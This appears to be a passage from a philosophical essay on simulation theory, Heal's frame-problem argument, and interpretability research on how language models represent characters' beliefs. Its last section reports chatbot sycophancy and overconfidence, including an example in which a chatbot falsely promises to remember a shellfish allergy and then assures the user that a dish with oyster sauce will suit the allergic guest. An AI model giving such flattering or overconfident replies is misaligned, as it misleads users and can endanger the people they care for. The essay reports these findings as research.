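If the stored information were refuted, people could still reason off-line and set aside their own opinions. Gordon thinks they could also still regard others as having minds. On his view, seeing Maya as having a mind means seeing her as another "I", someone in whose place Ben could imagine himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether losing this ability would make anyone worse at predicting behaviour, since people could perhaps use a theory of others' internal states without thinking of them as subjects. But if Gordon is right, Ben could lose all his generalisations about voters and still try to see the election from Maya's point of view. Unless he knew something particular about her, he would probably predict that she will vote for A.

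## The frame problem as an argument for simulation

Even Nichols and Stich, who give stored information the central role in mindreading, accept that people use their own reasoning to predict what others will infer. Heal thinks people have no alternative, because a theory that predicted what Maya will conclude from her beliefs would have to solve the frame problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence came across this problem in the 1960s, and philosophers have since turned it into a general question about relevance.

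### From moving boxes to relevance

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first stated the frame problem in 1969, as *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* recounts. It arises when a program has to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. Suppose the program stores the facts that a box is red and is in the hall, and someone moves the box to the kitchen. From a rule about moving things, the program can infer where the box is now, but not that it is still red. The programmer can add a rule that moving a thing doesn't change its colour, but she will need others for its weight, its contents and the colour of the walls. With 50 kinds of action and 100 properties, she could need nearly 5,000 rules for what each action leaves unchanged.

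Logicians have since found more concise ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them. It is harder to explain how a thinker can tell which events would change which things. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguishes six versions of the frame problem and explains how it leads to more general problems of relevance.

In its broad form, the frame problem is that any belief may be relevant to any other. The result of a bicycle race usually has nothing to do with dinner, but it does if the winner owns the restaurant and has promised free sushi. Nobody has stated rules for which beliefs matter to which others, and when. Checking every belief and discarding the irrelevant ones would take far too long, and one would still need a way to tell which ones are irrelevant.

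### One closed bridge

Maya orders from Yama Sushi at eight o'clock, and it usually delivers within an hour. She then hears that the police have closed the road bridge. Ben wonders whether she still expects to eat by nine.

If he simulates her, he supposes that the bridge is closed and thinks about dinner. The restaurant is across the river and the next road bridge is miles away, so he concludes that the food will be late and predicts that Maya will think so too. Then he remembers that the restaurant's couriers ride bicycles and can use the footbridge. Maya knows this as well, so he changes his prediction.

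A theory-theorist might say that Ben relies on a stored rule:

*If someone believes that a restaurant has accepted her order and usually delivers within an hour, she will expect her food within an hour.*

The rule needs an exception for people who believe that a bridge is closed. But the exception applies only if they also believe that the restaurant is on the other side, and it has its own exception for couriers on bicycles, unless the footbridge is flooded. Because these circumstances matter only in combination, the theory can't list them one by one. Ten circumstances, each of which Maya may or may not believe to hold, can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. A good theory wouldn't need a separate rule for every combination, since most of them make no difference. But it would have to specify which ones do, and ten circumstances already form 45 pairs and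 120 groups of three. There could also be more than ten, since a power cut or a large wedding party could delay the food too.

The theorist can shorten the rule by adding "other things being equal", but then Ben has to know when other things are equal. Stich and Nichols face this problem in their example about President Clinton's successor, where a stored theory yields the obvious answer only if Stich has no beliefs that would defeat the inference, "about conspiracies or impending coups, for example". To write the theory down, someone would have to replace "for example" with a complete list of such beliefs.

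### Heal's argument

Heal (1996), in *Simulation, theory, and content*, argues that simulation must be central to how people deal with the contents of others' mental states. Together with what she had written about the frame problem two years earlier, her case can be set out in five steps:

1. What someone will conclude from a new belief depends on which of her other beliefs are relevant to it.
2. A theory that predicted her conclusions would therefore have to include a theory of relevance.
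3. Nobody has a theory of relevance, even tacitly.
4. People nevertheless often predict one another's conclusions correctly.
5. They must therefore do it by thinking the matter through themselves.

Heal doesn't need to explain how relevance works. Ben has no idea why the couriers' bicycles came to mind, but his brain brings up such things when he plans his own dinner, and he can use this when he thinks about Maya's. Heal pointed out in 1994 that theory-theorists, by contrast, suppose that the frame problem has a solution that can be stated in finite form, and that everyone, Ben included, already tacitly knows it. They must mean more by this than that people can take account of background conditions when they think. She found the claim remarkable, especially as children are supposed to master the theory "at the mother's knee".

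The simulator also has to work out what is relevant. Suppose Ben has heard that the bridge is closed and Maya hasn't. To simulate Maya, he has to set aside the closure and whatever he has inferred from it, such as that the food will be late, while keeping what he knows independently. But he does the same when he asks what would have happened if the bridge had stayed open. On Heal's view this takes no separate ability, as with the late train. If learning that the bridge is closed would lead Ben to conclude that the food will be late, then supposing that it is closed should lead him to conclude that the food will be late in that case. So he doesn't need a new solution to the frame problem when he turns from his own plans to Maya's beliefs.

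The fourth step is plausible, although the experiments on predicting other people's reasoning mostly use short puzzles that state the relevant facts. Conversation provides some evidence for it. If Ben asks whether dinner will be late and Maya answers, "They've closed the bridge," she is counting on him to see why this matters.

### Whether the theory could be tacit

The third step is the weakest. Linguists haven't managed to state a complete grammar of English, but they don't conclude that English speakers lack one. Similarly, researchers' failure to state a theory of relevance doesn't show that nobody tacitly knows one, and Heal doesn't claim to have proved that nobody does.

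The comparison with grammar has limits, though. A speaker can tell that "the bridge are closed" is ungrammatical without knowing anything about bridges, but almost anything she knows may be relevant to judging whether the closure affects dinner.

Suppose Ben does have a tacit theory of relevance, which makes him think of the bicycles when he plans his own dinner. That theory concerns how facts about bridges, couriers and food bear on one another. If he uses it to work out what Maya will conclude, he is simulating her. To predict her as theory-theorists describe, he would need another theory, about how she takes account of such facts, and that theory is as hard to believe in as Harris's second grammar. So the argument allows for tacit theories, but makes it unlikely that the one Ben uses to predict Maya is a theory of minds.

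Nichols and Stich describe a case in which someone predicts a thought purely from rules about thoughts. Cam belongs to a sect whose language contains two connectives, "blip" and "blap", which Jack doesn't understand. Jack learns that members who have held a belief of the form "p blip q" for more than three days, or during a full moon, also come to believe "blap q". When Jack hears that Cam has held such a belief for weeks, he can predict the further belief without understanding either one. Nichols and Stich conclude that people can predict a thought without thinking about its subject matter. They are right, but Jack succeeds only because someone has told him everything that affects the outcome. If some rumours could also stop members from drawing the conclusion, Jack would have no way of guessing which ones.

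A theory-theorist could also say that Ben's predictions don't have to be perfect, so he can get by with a few rules of thumb, such as considering only the facts that come to mind most easily. But Chow argues that the heuristic solutions he examines fail to address an important part of the frame problem. And if Ben relies on what comes to his own mind, he is already using himself as a model of Maya.

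### Borrowing the predictor's own knowledge

Some theory-theorists deny that they need a theory of relevance. Nichols and Stich suggest that the stored theory might just contain a rule to assume that others believe what is true, and that people might fill in the details from their knowledge of physics or anything else. They cite the philosopher Hartry Field, who proposed that we credit people with the obvious consequences of what they explicitly believe, and Dennett, who proposed that we credit them with the beliefs they ought to have, given what they can perceive, what they need to know and what has happened to them.

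Each of these principles can be stated in a sentence, but Ben can't work out from any of them alone whether Maya will expect her food to be late. To apply Field's principle, he has to decide whether a late dinner is an obvious consequence of the closed bridge, and he does that by thinking about the bridge.

Saxe, who defends a theory-based account, agrees in a message quoted by Gordon that people explain most everyday actions by citing facts and mention mental states only as "exceptions, corrections". Gordon replies that facts carry over automatically to other people only if the system that plans our own actions also interprets theirs. A theory-theorist would have to add the carry-over as a separate assumption, and the theory would then contribute much less to the prediction.

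Nichols and Stich wouldn't mind this result, since they regard Heal's opponent as a straw man. But even if nobody holds the view Heal attacks, her argument is a problem for eliminativists, because a theory consisting of little more than "people believe the obvious consequences of what they believe" contains very few claims for them to refute.

### Learning what matters from examples

Heal's argument is less convincing if people can learn what is relevant without learning rules. *Why Children Don't have to Solve the Frame Problems* observes that children acquire an unbounded number of beliefs, which should be impossible if the frame problem is as hard as it looks. It traces this puzzle to a false assumption about the nature of representation. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* keeps the idea of internal representations but proposes that people create them as needed,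 as working memory, long-term memory and what is happening around them continually interact. On this proposal, Ben wouldn't need a stored list of everything that could delay a dinner.

Both proposals concern how people think about the world, so a simulation theorist can accept either. But a theory-theorist could say that Ben has learned about Maya's thinking in a similar way, from many examples of what people conclude. This knowledge would be a theory in the broad sense that Stich and Nichols prefer. Language models make this more plausible, because they learn to predict people's conclusions from text without anyone writing rules for them.

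The absence of rules therefore can't establish Heal's third step. The remaining argument is from economy. To predict what people will conclude about bridges and dinners, a learner has to learn a lot about both. Ben already has this knowledge and reasons with it, so he would gain little by learning separately how other people reason with theirs. This is a good reason to expect that he simulates, but it isn't the *a priori* proof Heal hoped for, since brains may wastefully duplicate knowledge and reasoning.

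### Working out what someone is doing

William Wilkerson argued in 2001 that the frame problem arises before anyone begins to theorise or simulate. Maya is standing at the window with her phone in her hand. She is also looking at the river, putting off some work and waiting for a courier. These descriptions may all be true, but they lead to different predictions. Ben has to find the relevant one before he can use either method. Wilkerson thought that finding the relevant description is much of the work of understanding people, and that it requires extensive knowledge of their physical, social and cultural worlds.

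This is a serious objection to the view that simulation explains all of mindreading. It doesn't apply to Heal's argument, which covers only predictions that start from what someone is already known to think. Also, the knowledge Wilkerson has in mind is largely about phones, couriers and local customs. Some of it may be false, but that wouldn't show that there are no beliefs, just as a mistake about vegetarians wouldn't.

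Others hope to avoid the difficulty by denying that people have to infer what is on someone's mind from her behaviour. Seemann reports that many philosophers blame the frame problem on theories that require this inference, and that opponents of those theories hold that people can perceive mental life directly in what others do. Ben may be able to see that Maya is waiting for someone, but he can't see what she will conclude when she remembers the footbridge.

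### Desires and emotions

In 1996, Heal thought simulation was much less clearly relevant to a mental state's other features than to its content. Ben can work out that Maya will be annoyed that her food is late, but how annoyed she will be may depend on her temperament and whether she had lunch. He won't discover that by thinking about the same things she is thinking about.

The argument covers part of decision-making. If Maya expects a long wait, she might cancel the order, cook some pasta or walk across the footbridge to collect the sushi. The options that occur to her, and what she expects from each, depend on what she finds relevant, so a theory of her decision would face the frame problem again. Heal adds that believing something and wanting it aren't separate abilities in the way that riding a bicycle and extracting square roots are. Someone who wants her sushi to arrive normally stops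 trying to get it once she believes that it has arrived. If she believes that only half of the order has come, she tries to get the rest. On this view, a person who can think about the sushi arriving can grasp the content of both the belief and the desire.

But he may still be unable to make decisions from someone else's desires, and Heal agrees with Stich and Nichols that each kind of state needs to be considered separately. Even inference may involve more than one mechanism. If the mind contains dozens of specialised mechanisms, as some evolutionary psychologists believe, researchers would have to find out which can run off-line.

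Identifying the relevant facts also doesn't determine how Maya weighs late sushi against prompt pasta. The frame problem is therefore compatible with the hybrid that Stich and Nichols sketched in 1997, in which stored principles take over for decisions.

### The core of mindreading and the eliminativist

The immunity argument assumes that people predict one another by simulation, and the experiments on lottery tickets and mugs left this assumption in dispute. Heal's argument would support the assumption for inference, whatever those experiments showed. If Heal is right, people can't be applying a theory of mind when they work out what Maya will conclude from what she believes. That step therefore can't make folk psychology a false theory, even if people combine it with false information about one another.

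The eliminativist can accept this and still attack the general premises about belief and desire that Heal concedes. The eliminativist can also question the assumption, in the first step, that people have beliefs that bear on one another because of what those beliefs are about.

Heal is sympathetic to the more ambitious conclusion that no natural science could ever give a complete theory of thoughts, and that people would always have to simulate, although she doesn't claim to have made it plausible. We identify thoughts by what they represent, and we understand what they do by seeing what it makes sense to conclude from them. The conclusion follows if there is no other way to understand them. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside*, Heal (2000) connects simulation with the idea that we can sometimes understand creatures with minds "from the inside".

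An eliminativist might welcome this conclusion, because it would give her a new reason for her view that a mature science of the mind and brain will make no use of beliefs and desires. Heal could reply that beliefs may exist without belonging to any natural science, but she could then no longer hope that science will one day show that the eliminativist is wrong.

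## How language models track beliefs, and whether they do it by theory

Language models can usually predict where Sally will look for her marble, although nobody programmed a theory of mind into them. They may have acquired a tacit theory of how people think while learning to predict text, or they may work out what Sally believes with the same machinery that produces their own answers. Psychologists who study this question in people have to rely mostly on errors, response times and brain scans. With a model, researchers can also change some of the numbers inside it and see how its answers change.

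### What the models get right and wrong

In a study published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty tasks by hand so that the models couldn't have memorised them. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes could mislead an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered "chocolate".

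Newer models do much better on the standard tasks. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, and all four solved every simple story like Sally's. The researchers also wrote new tasks modelled on Ullman's, and the models solved most of these. But none fully solved the tasks with a transparent container, or those in which an object lies on something instead of inside it. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a "classic false belief task", and Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, although he could now see the flower on the suitcase.

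There were only two versions of each altered task, so the scores are rough. A larger set of results, which de Haan and colleagues took from a 2025 study, shows a similar error. In one benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview was right about every false belief but only 36% of the true ones, while GPT-4o was right about 38.5% of the false beliefs and 80.5% of the true ones. Someone who assumed that people never notice changes would make o1-preview's mistakes, and someone who forgot that people can miss things would make GPT-4o's.

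Models can also confuse what a person believes with what is true. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt stating that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. A model that has learned it is in New Jersey may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where it really is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. The paper reports such failures in GPT, Gemini and Claude models as well as in smaller ones. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tested models on new stories generated by a program. Most models tracked events better than they tracked what characters believed or wanted.

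Newer models have come out since most of these tests, so some of the failures may already be gone. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes leading models as matching people on many tests while remaining sensitive to simple changes.

### What the tests measure

Researchers disagree about what these scores show. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think this is partly because researchers mean different things by having a theory of mind. Some mean only that a model gives the same answers as people. Others mean that it computes the answers in the same way, or even that this shared method is a theory. As an analogy, Hu and colleagues describe a program that looks up each product in a table, which may give the right answers but hasn't learned to multiply.

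Developers who add each failed example to a model's training extend such a table without improving the method. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that anyone can download, because nobody can quietly update a downloaded copy between tests.

Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with belief. Someone who didn't know what "transparent" meant would get Ullman's bag wrong, even if she understood other people well. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the tasks their models failed require picturing the scene. In a 2024 experiment, people also did worse when researchers altered the tasks in this way, though not nearly as badly as the models. The wording can also mislead, since a reader told that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag may reasonably infer that the label matters.

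Others object that the tests leave out what matters in practice. *Position* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them, and describes simple cases where open models predict well but do not adapt well. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that a model usually reads the whole story, including the parts a character misses, so it can be hard to tell whether its answer reflects what the character believes or what the model has read.

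These are good reasons to interpret scores carefully. But even a perfect score on a flawless test wouldn't show whether a model was using a theory or simulating, because either could produce the right answers.

### Finding Noor's belief inside a model

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk without her noticing. Noor still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, but the reader knows that it contains almond milk. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like this to test whether a model distinguishes a character's belief from the reader's.

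A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and colleagues gave the model Mistral-7B each story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they then trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on that output. One predicted whether the statement was true according to the reader, and the other predicted whether it was true according to Noor.

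Probes could decode the reader's point of view from many attention heads. For Noor's point of view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Some heads encoded both points of view, so a probe on those heads could detect whether Noor and the reader agreed.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the outputs of the best heads in the direction that represented "true for Noor, false for the reader". Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Shifting the outputs in random directions had almost no effect.

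The result is less impressive for the second model tested, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The change may have made the model more likely to answer that characters are mistaken, without making it better at telling when they are. For Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, which is better evidence that the researchers found something the model uses to distinguish the two points of view.

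### How a model retrieves the answer

Finding where a model keeps Noor's belief doesn't explain how it gets from a question to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in Llama-3-70B, using even simpler stories. In one of them, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It gets to "coffee" in four steps:

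1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels things by their order in the story. Bob is character 1 and Carla character 2, the bottle is object 1 and the cup object 2.
2. In layers 33 to 38, it holds these labels at the words for the drinks. At "coffee" it stores "character 2, object 2", together with the label "drink 2".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token. An attention head uses them to look back for the place with matching labels and retrieves "drink 2".
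4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model looks back again, this time for drink 2, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such search a lookback, which is like finding a library book by its shelf mark. They suggest that models learn to work this way because a story comes before any question about it, so it helps to store labels that a later question can match.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They then copied the numbers at the last token from that run into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it would fit if the numbers meant "drink 1" at that point, since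 drink 1 in the original story was beer. The researchers found the same pattern across 80 stories the model had answered correctly.

When asked what Carla believes is in the bottle, the model should answer "unknown", because she didn't see Bob fill it. If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, the answer becomes "beer". The model marks the sentence about who can see whom, and a further lookback brings information about Bob's action to the question. Because the stories have only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this information is.

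Carla doesn't know what is in the bottle, whereas Noor is mistaken about the milk, but the same mechanism could handle Noor's case. The model would link Noor and the pitcher to the oat milk, and would link her to the almond milk only if the story stated that she saw the swap. Prakash and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in the collection of stories that includes Noor's.

### Whether the model reuses its own machinery

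If the components that produce a model's own answers also produced a character's answers, the model would be doing something like what Ben does when he simulates Maya. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested a simple version of this idea in three model families. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it really is.

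Researchers found that the model holds the colour in a small part of its internal numbers, called a slot. When they copied the slot from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red into one in which she believes it is blue, the model's answer about Anna's belief changed to red. A slot they had found using only questions about belief also controlled the answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. So the model uses largely the same store for what Anna believes and for what is true.

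The model chooses between the two at the question, where one set of numbers selects the believed colour and another selects the real one. Steele and colleagues call these sets routers. When a model was about to give the real colour, inserting the belief router made it give the colour Anna believed it was. Inserting the reality router did the reverse. Each router had little effect on the other's task. When the researchers removed the belief router from one model, its accuracy about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

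Wang and colleagues found more separation between beliefs and facts in Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Switching off one attention head reduced its accuracy about what people believe from 86% to 34%, but its accuracy about the facts only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced its accuracy about the facts to 21% and raised its accuracy about beliefs to 100%. Those three heads apparently keep the model from repeating what the prompt attributes to someone. An AI research system designed and ran these experiments, but the researchers report similar results in other small models.

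The shared slot shows that the model reuses memory, which theory-theorists can easily accept, since anyone who applies a theory needs somewhere to keep the facts. A simulation theorist could compare the slot to a reused mechanism and the routers to quarantine. But simulation theory claims that people reuse their reasoning or decision-making, whereas this slot only holds a colour, and the model only has to retrieve what the text states.

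Studying what a character infers would be more informative. Researchers could adapt the test that Stich and Nichols proposed for people with damaged decision-making. They could disable the components a model uses to conclude that the keys are in the kitchen because they aren't in the hall, then ask it what a character with the same information will conclude. If the model got both its own conclusion and its prediction about the character wrong, it would probably be simulating the character. If it could no longer draw the conclusion itself but still predicted that the character would, it would be using something more like a theory.

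### Whether each principle has its own cause

On the Evans and Davies criterion, a model tacitly knows a principle only if it has a separate state that helps cause all the answers the principle explains. A likely candidate for such a principle is that a character believes an object is as she last saw it.

Some evidence supports this. Steele and colleagues used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. The model also stored the colour it worked out for Carol in largely the same slot as colours that the text stated outright. The directions that Zhu and colleagues found with questions about belief also improved Mistral's answers about what mistaken characters would do, from 30% to 40% correct. This suggests that one state contributes to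 several kinds of answer.

But Steele and colleagues didn't find the part of the model that works out what Carol believes from what she saw. If a model had one state for the general principle that people know what they can see, it should also give the right answers about transparent bags and flowers on suitcases. The models that failed those tasks may have learned something narrower, such as how stories usually continue after someone leaves the room.

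The routers meet the criterion more clearly, since removing the belief router takes away a model's right answers about belief but leaves its other right answers mostly intact. In one model, a router found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". But it is less clear that this is knowledge about minds. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models handle fictional, hypothetical and past situations with the same arrangement of a slot and a router. If so, a model that distinguishes Anna's belief from reality is doing much the same as one that distinguishes the colour a cup had last year from the colour it has now. Such a router might best fit the principle that some sentences describe a situation other than the present one, which could be true even if nobody had beliefs.

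*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use connected mechanisms to answer questions about mental states and to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. The more tasks a component serves, the harder it is to match that component with a single principle about belief.

### Whether there is only one translation

Some networks, perhaps including Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, may have no unique translation into statements that could be false. The newer studies show that a language model can be easier to translate, at least for the story it has just read. Researchers can change the model's representation of what colour Anna believes the cup to be and predict the model's new answer.

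Even here, the model's stored information can be described in more than one way. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the word for the colour in one model, and the probe perfectly distinguished Anna's belief about the colour from the real colour. On that evidence, the model could be described as storing "Anna believes the cup is blue" at that word. Their interventions suggest instead that the slot there holds only "blue", with an instruction at the question to use Anna's version. The interventions are better evidence about what the model does, since they change its answers. But the researchers warn that a method powerful enough to find such a slot can sometimes find one that the model doesn't normally use. They take several precautions against this, including checks on normal runs of the model.

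General principles are harder to translate. A model stores what it has read about Anna in the numbers it computes for that text, but anything it has learned about people in general is in its weights. Nobody has found a sentence such as "people know what they see" there. A researcher could sum up the model's behaviour by that principle, or by the principle that characters know whatever the text says they observed. Both fit the stories about Carla and Carol, but only the second fits a model that fails with the transparent bag. Further tests can rule out more principles, though several might always remain. An eliminativist who wants to show that the model holds a false theory would then have to choose which of them to refute.

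### Asking the model to take a perspective

*Think Twice* (2023) proposes a prompting method explicitly based on the work of Goldman and Gordon. The model first works out what a character knows, then answers the question from her position. For Noor, it would leave out the sentence about the almond milk and then say what is in the pitcher. The paper reports that this improves performance.

The second stage is a good example of simulation. The model answers an ordinary question about a pitcher and uses the answer as Noor's belief. But to leave out the right sentence, it must already have recognised that Noor doesn't know about the swap. Recognising this is the difficult part of the task, and a model might do it by applying a rule about who knows what. The same question arises about how Sam chooses his inputs in Bayer's example of the hikers and the bear. The improvement also has a simpler explanation,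 which is that it's easier to answer questions about a shorter text without the distracting sentence.

The prompt therefore shows that models can simulate characters to some extent when someone arranges the steps for them, but not what they do without that help. De Haan and colleagues found that Claude sometimes listed what each character knew without being told to, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer.

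### Learning what is relevant

The models' success on belief tasks weakens Heal's argument from the frame problem, because it supports the objection that a system can learn from examples what is relevant. Steele and colleagues report that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what characters could know.

But most of the stories hardly raise the frame problem. They mention two or three characters, one or two objects and little else, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant facts among everything it has learned. Some otherwise successful models failed when a task did depend on such a fact, for instance that people can see through clear plastic. Newer models may well succeed, but perhaps by thinking the matter through themselves and attributing the conclusion to the character, as Heal thinks people do.

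The evidence against Heal would be stronger if a model predicted people's conclusions about a subject, such as bridges, very well but couldn't reason about the subject itself. None of the studies described here includes an example of this.

### Right answers without true claims

The lookbacks that lead from Carla and her cup to "coffee" are a procedure, so they can fail but can't be false. Language models therefore make it more plausible that a system could answer questions about beliefs without storing any statements about how minds work. They don't show that people do it this way, since people may use a quite different mechanism.

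If a model nearly always described characters as mistaken, for instance, an eliminativist could still write down a false generalisation that matched its answers, as with Barker's altered module. But refuting that generalisation would show only that the model attributes the wrong beliefs, not that there are no beliefs to attribute.

She can also accept every successful result. Noor and Carla are fictional, and the people who wrote the tests used folk psychology to decide which answers were correct. A model that scores 100% has therefore learned to attribute beliefs as people do, and it would get the same score even if people had no beliefs.

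## Predicting language models by putting oneself in their place

On Monday, Ben tells a chatbot that Maya is allergic to shellfish, and it replies that it will remember. On Friday he starts a new conversation, describes the dinner he is planning for her, including greens in oyster sauce, and asks whether it will suit her. He expects a warning about the sauce, because he would give one in the chatbot's place. Instead, the chatbot replies that it is sure Maya will love the meal.

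When the simulation theorists Heal and Goldman answered Dennett's argument about the suspension bridge, they granted that simulating a radically different system requires a theory of it. Whether Ben needs a theory of chatbots therefore depends on how much chatbots resemble him.

### Three places where the resemblance may fail

Ben's first mistake was about the inputs. He started, without adjustment, from everything he remembered about Monday. The chatbot works from a text that contains the current conversation, instructions from its developers and, in some products, notes saved from earlier conversations. If the allergy isn't in that text, the model can't take it into account, whatever it replied on Monday. Once Ben knows this, he can imagine being someone who has read only Friday's message. He makes the same kind of adjustment for Maya when she hasn't heard that a restaurant has closed,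 but to make it for the chatbot he needs to know something about how chatbots work.

Suppose Ben mentions the allergy again on Friday. In the chatbot's place, he would check the ingredients because he doesn't want Maya to fall ill. The model produces its reply by predicting one token at a time, with probabilities shaped by its later training. This may well produce the warning Ben would give, but it may also produce a different reply. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that when language models state their assumptions about users, they give validation-seeking high scores, above 0.72 on average. A model might therefore treat Ben's question as a request for reassurance when he wants someone to check the menu.

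Finally, Ben has to interpret the output. If he told a friend "I'm sure", he would normally be reporting how confident he felt, but a model may produce the same words because they often begin a friendly reply. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. All were overconfident, though most could tell to some extent which tasks they would manage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that more recent models were also overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

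People are often overconfident too, so overconfidence alone doesn't make models unlike them. It would matter more if a model's confident tone had little to do with how likely its answer was to be right.

### Facts learned in one direction

People hardly think of reversing a fact as a separate ability, so it was an early surprise that language models can fail at it. A model that learns in training that the owner of Yama Sushi is Kenji Mori may correctly answer who owns Yama Sushi, yet be unable to say which restaurant Kenji Mori owns. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this kind of failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse.

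The reversal curse is usually described as a model's failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this description can be misleading, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Every sparrow is a bird, for example, but not every bird is a sparrow. A fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "owns" and "belongs to".

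Ben wouldn't predict this failure by imagining that he knew who owned the restaurant. A person who understands that Kenji Mori owns Yama Sushi can usually name either one when asked about the other, and common sense treats this knowledge as a single belief. People do have similar difficulties with some material, such as a poem they know by heart, where they may need a moment to say which line comes before a given one.

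Researchers have found ways to reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes one, and other researchers train models to fill in missing words from the text on both sides instead of only predicting the next word. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this second method works only if the training explicitly makes the model predict the term it would otherwise only have started from. Even then, the evidence suggests that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. Researchers were thus still working on the reversal curse in 2026, but experiments on training methods don't show how often the latest commercial chatbots fail in this way. A chatbot that answers both questions correctly may have been trained on text that states the fact in both directions.

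### Generalising from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people decide what else a model can do after seeing one of its answers. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. She then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change her estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

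Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs that did and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a mistake about chemistry would lower their confidence about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy wouldn't affect their confidence about arithmetic.

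These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they sometimes failed with the model Llama-2. It correctly worked out which position Claire was playing in a football match after some players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it got Alice's position wrong. It also correctly answered a question about saving and spending but failed a short sum with negative numbers. Newer models would probably get these particular questions right.

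The researchers then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If *b* is a person's confidence in an answer, each correct answer adds *b* to the score and each wrong answer adds *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* represents how serious mistakes are. They divided the total by the highest possible score. Someone who weighs mistakes this way would use the model only when her confidence was at least *α*/(1 + *α*). GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) when that threshold was 50% and the worst (0.379) when it was 99%, though the best score at 99% was only 0.392.

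The eight models therefore scored almost the same at that threshold, where the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were in wrong answers. People have more confidence in a model that is usually right, so its remaining mistakes count heavily against it unless people can predict them. The result shows that people can't easily foresee a good model's mistakes, but not that they understand good models less well than bad ones. The confidence figures were also BERT's estimates, not responses from new participants.

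Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, studied the related habit of expecting an AI system to find hard what people find hard. When the system fails an easy task, people may therefore wrongly conclude that it is poor in general. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes their summary of a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, users lost more trust after those that were unlike what they had expected from a human.

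### Judging whether an answer is right

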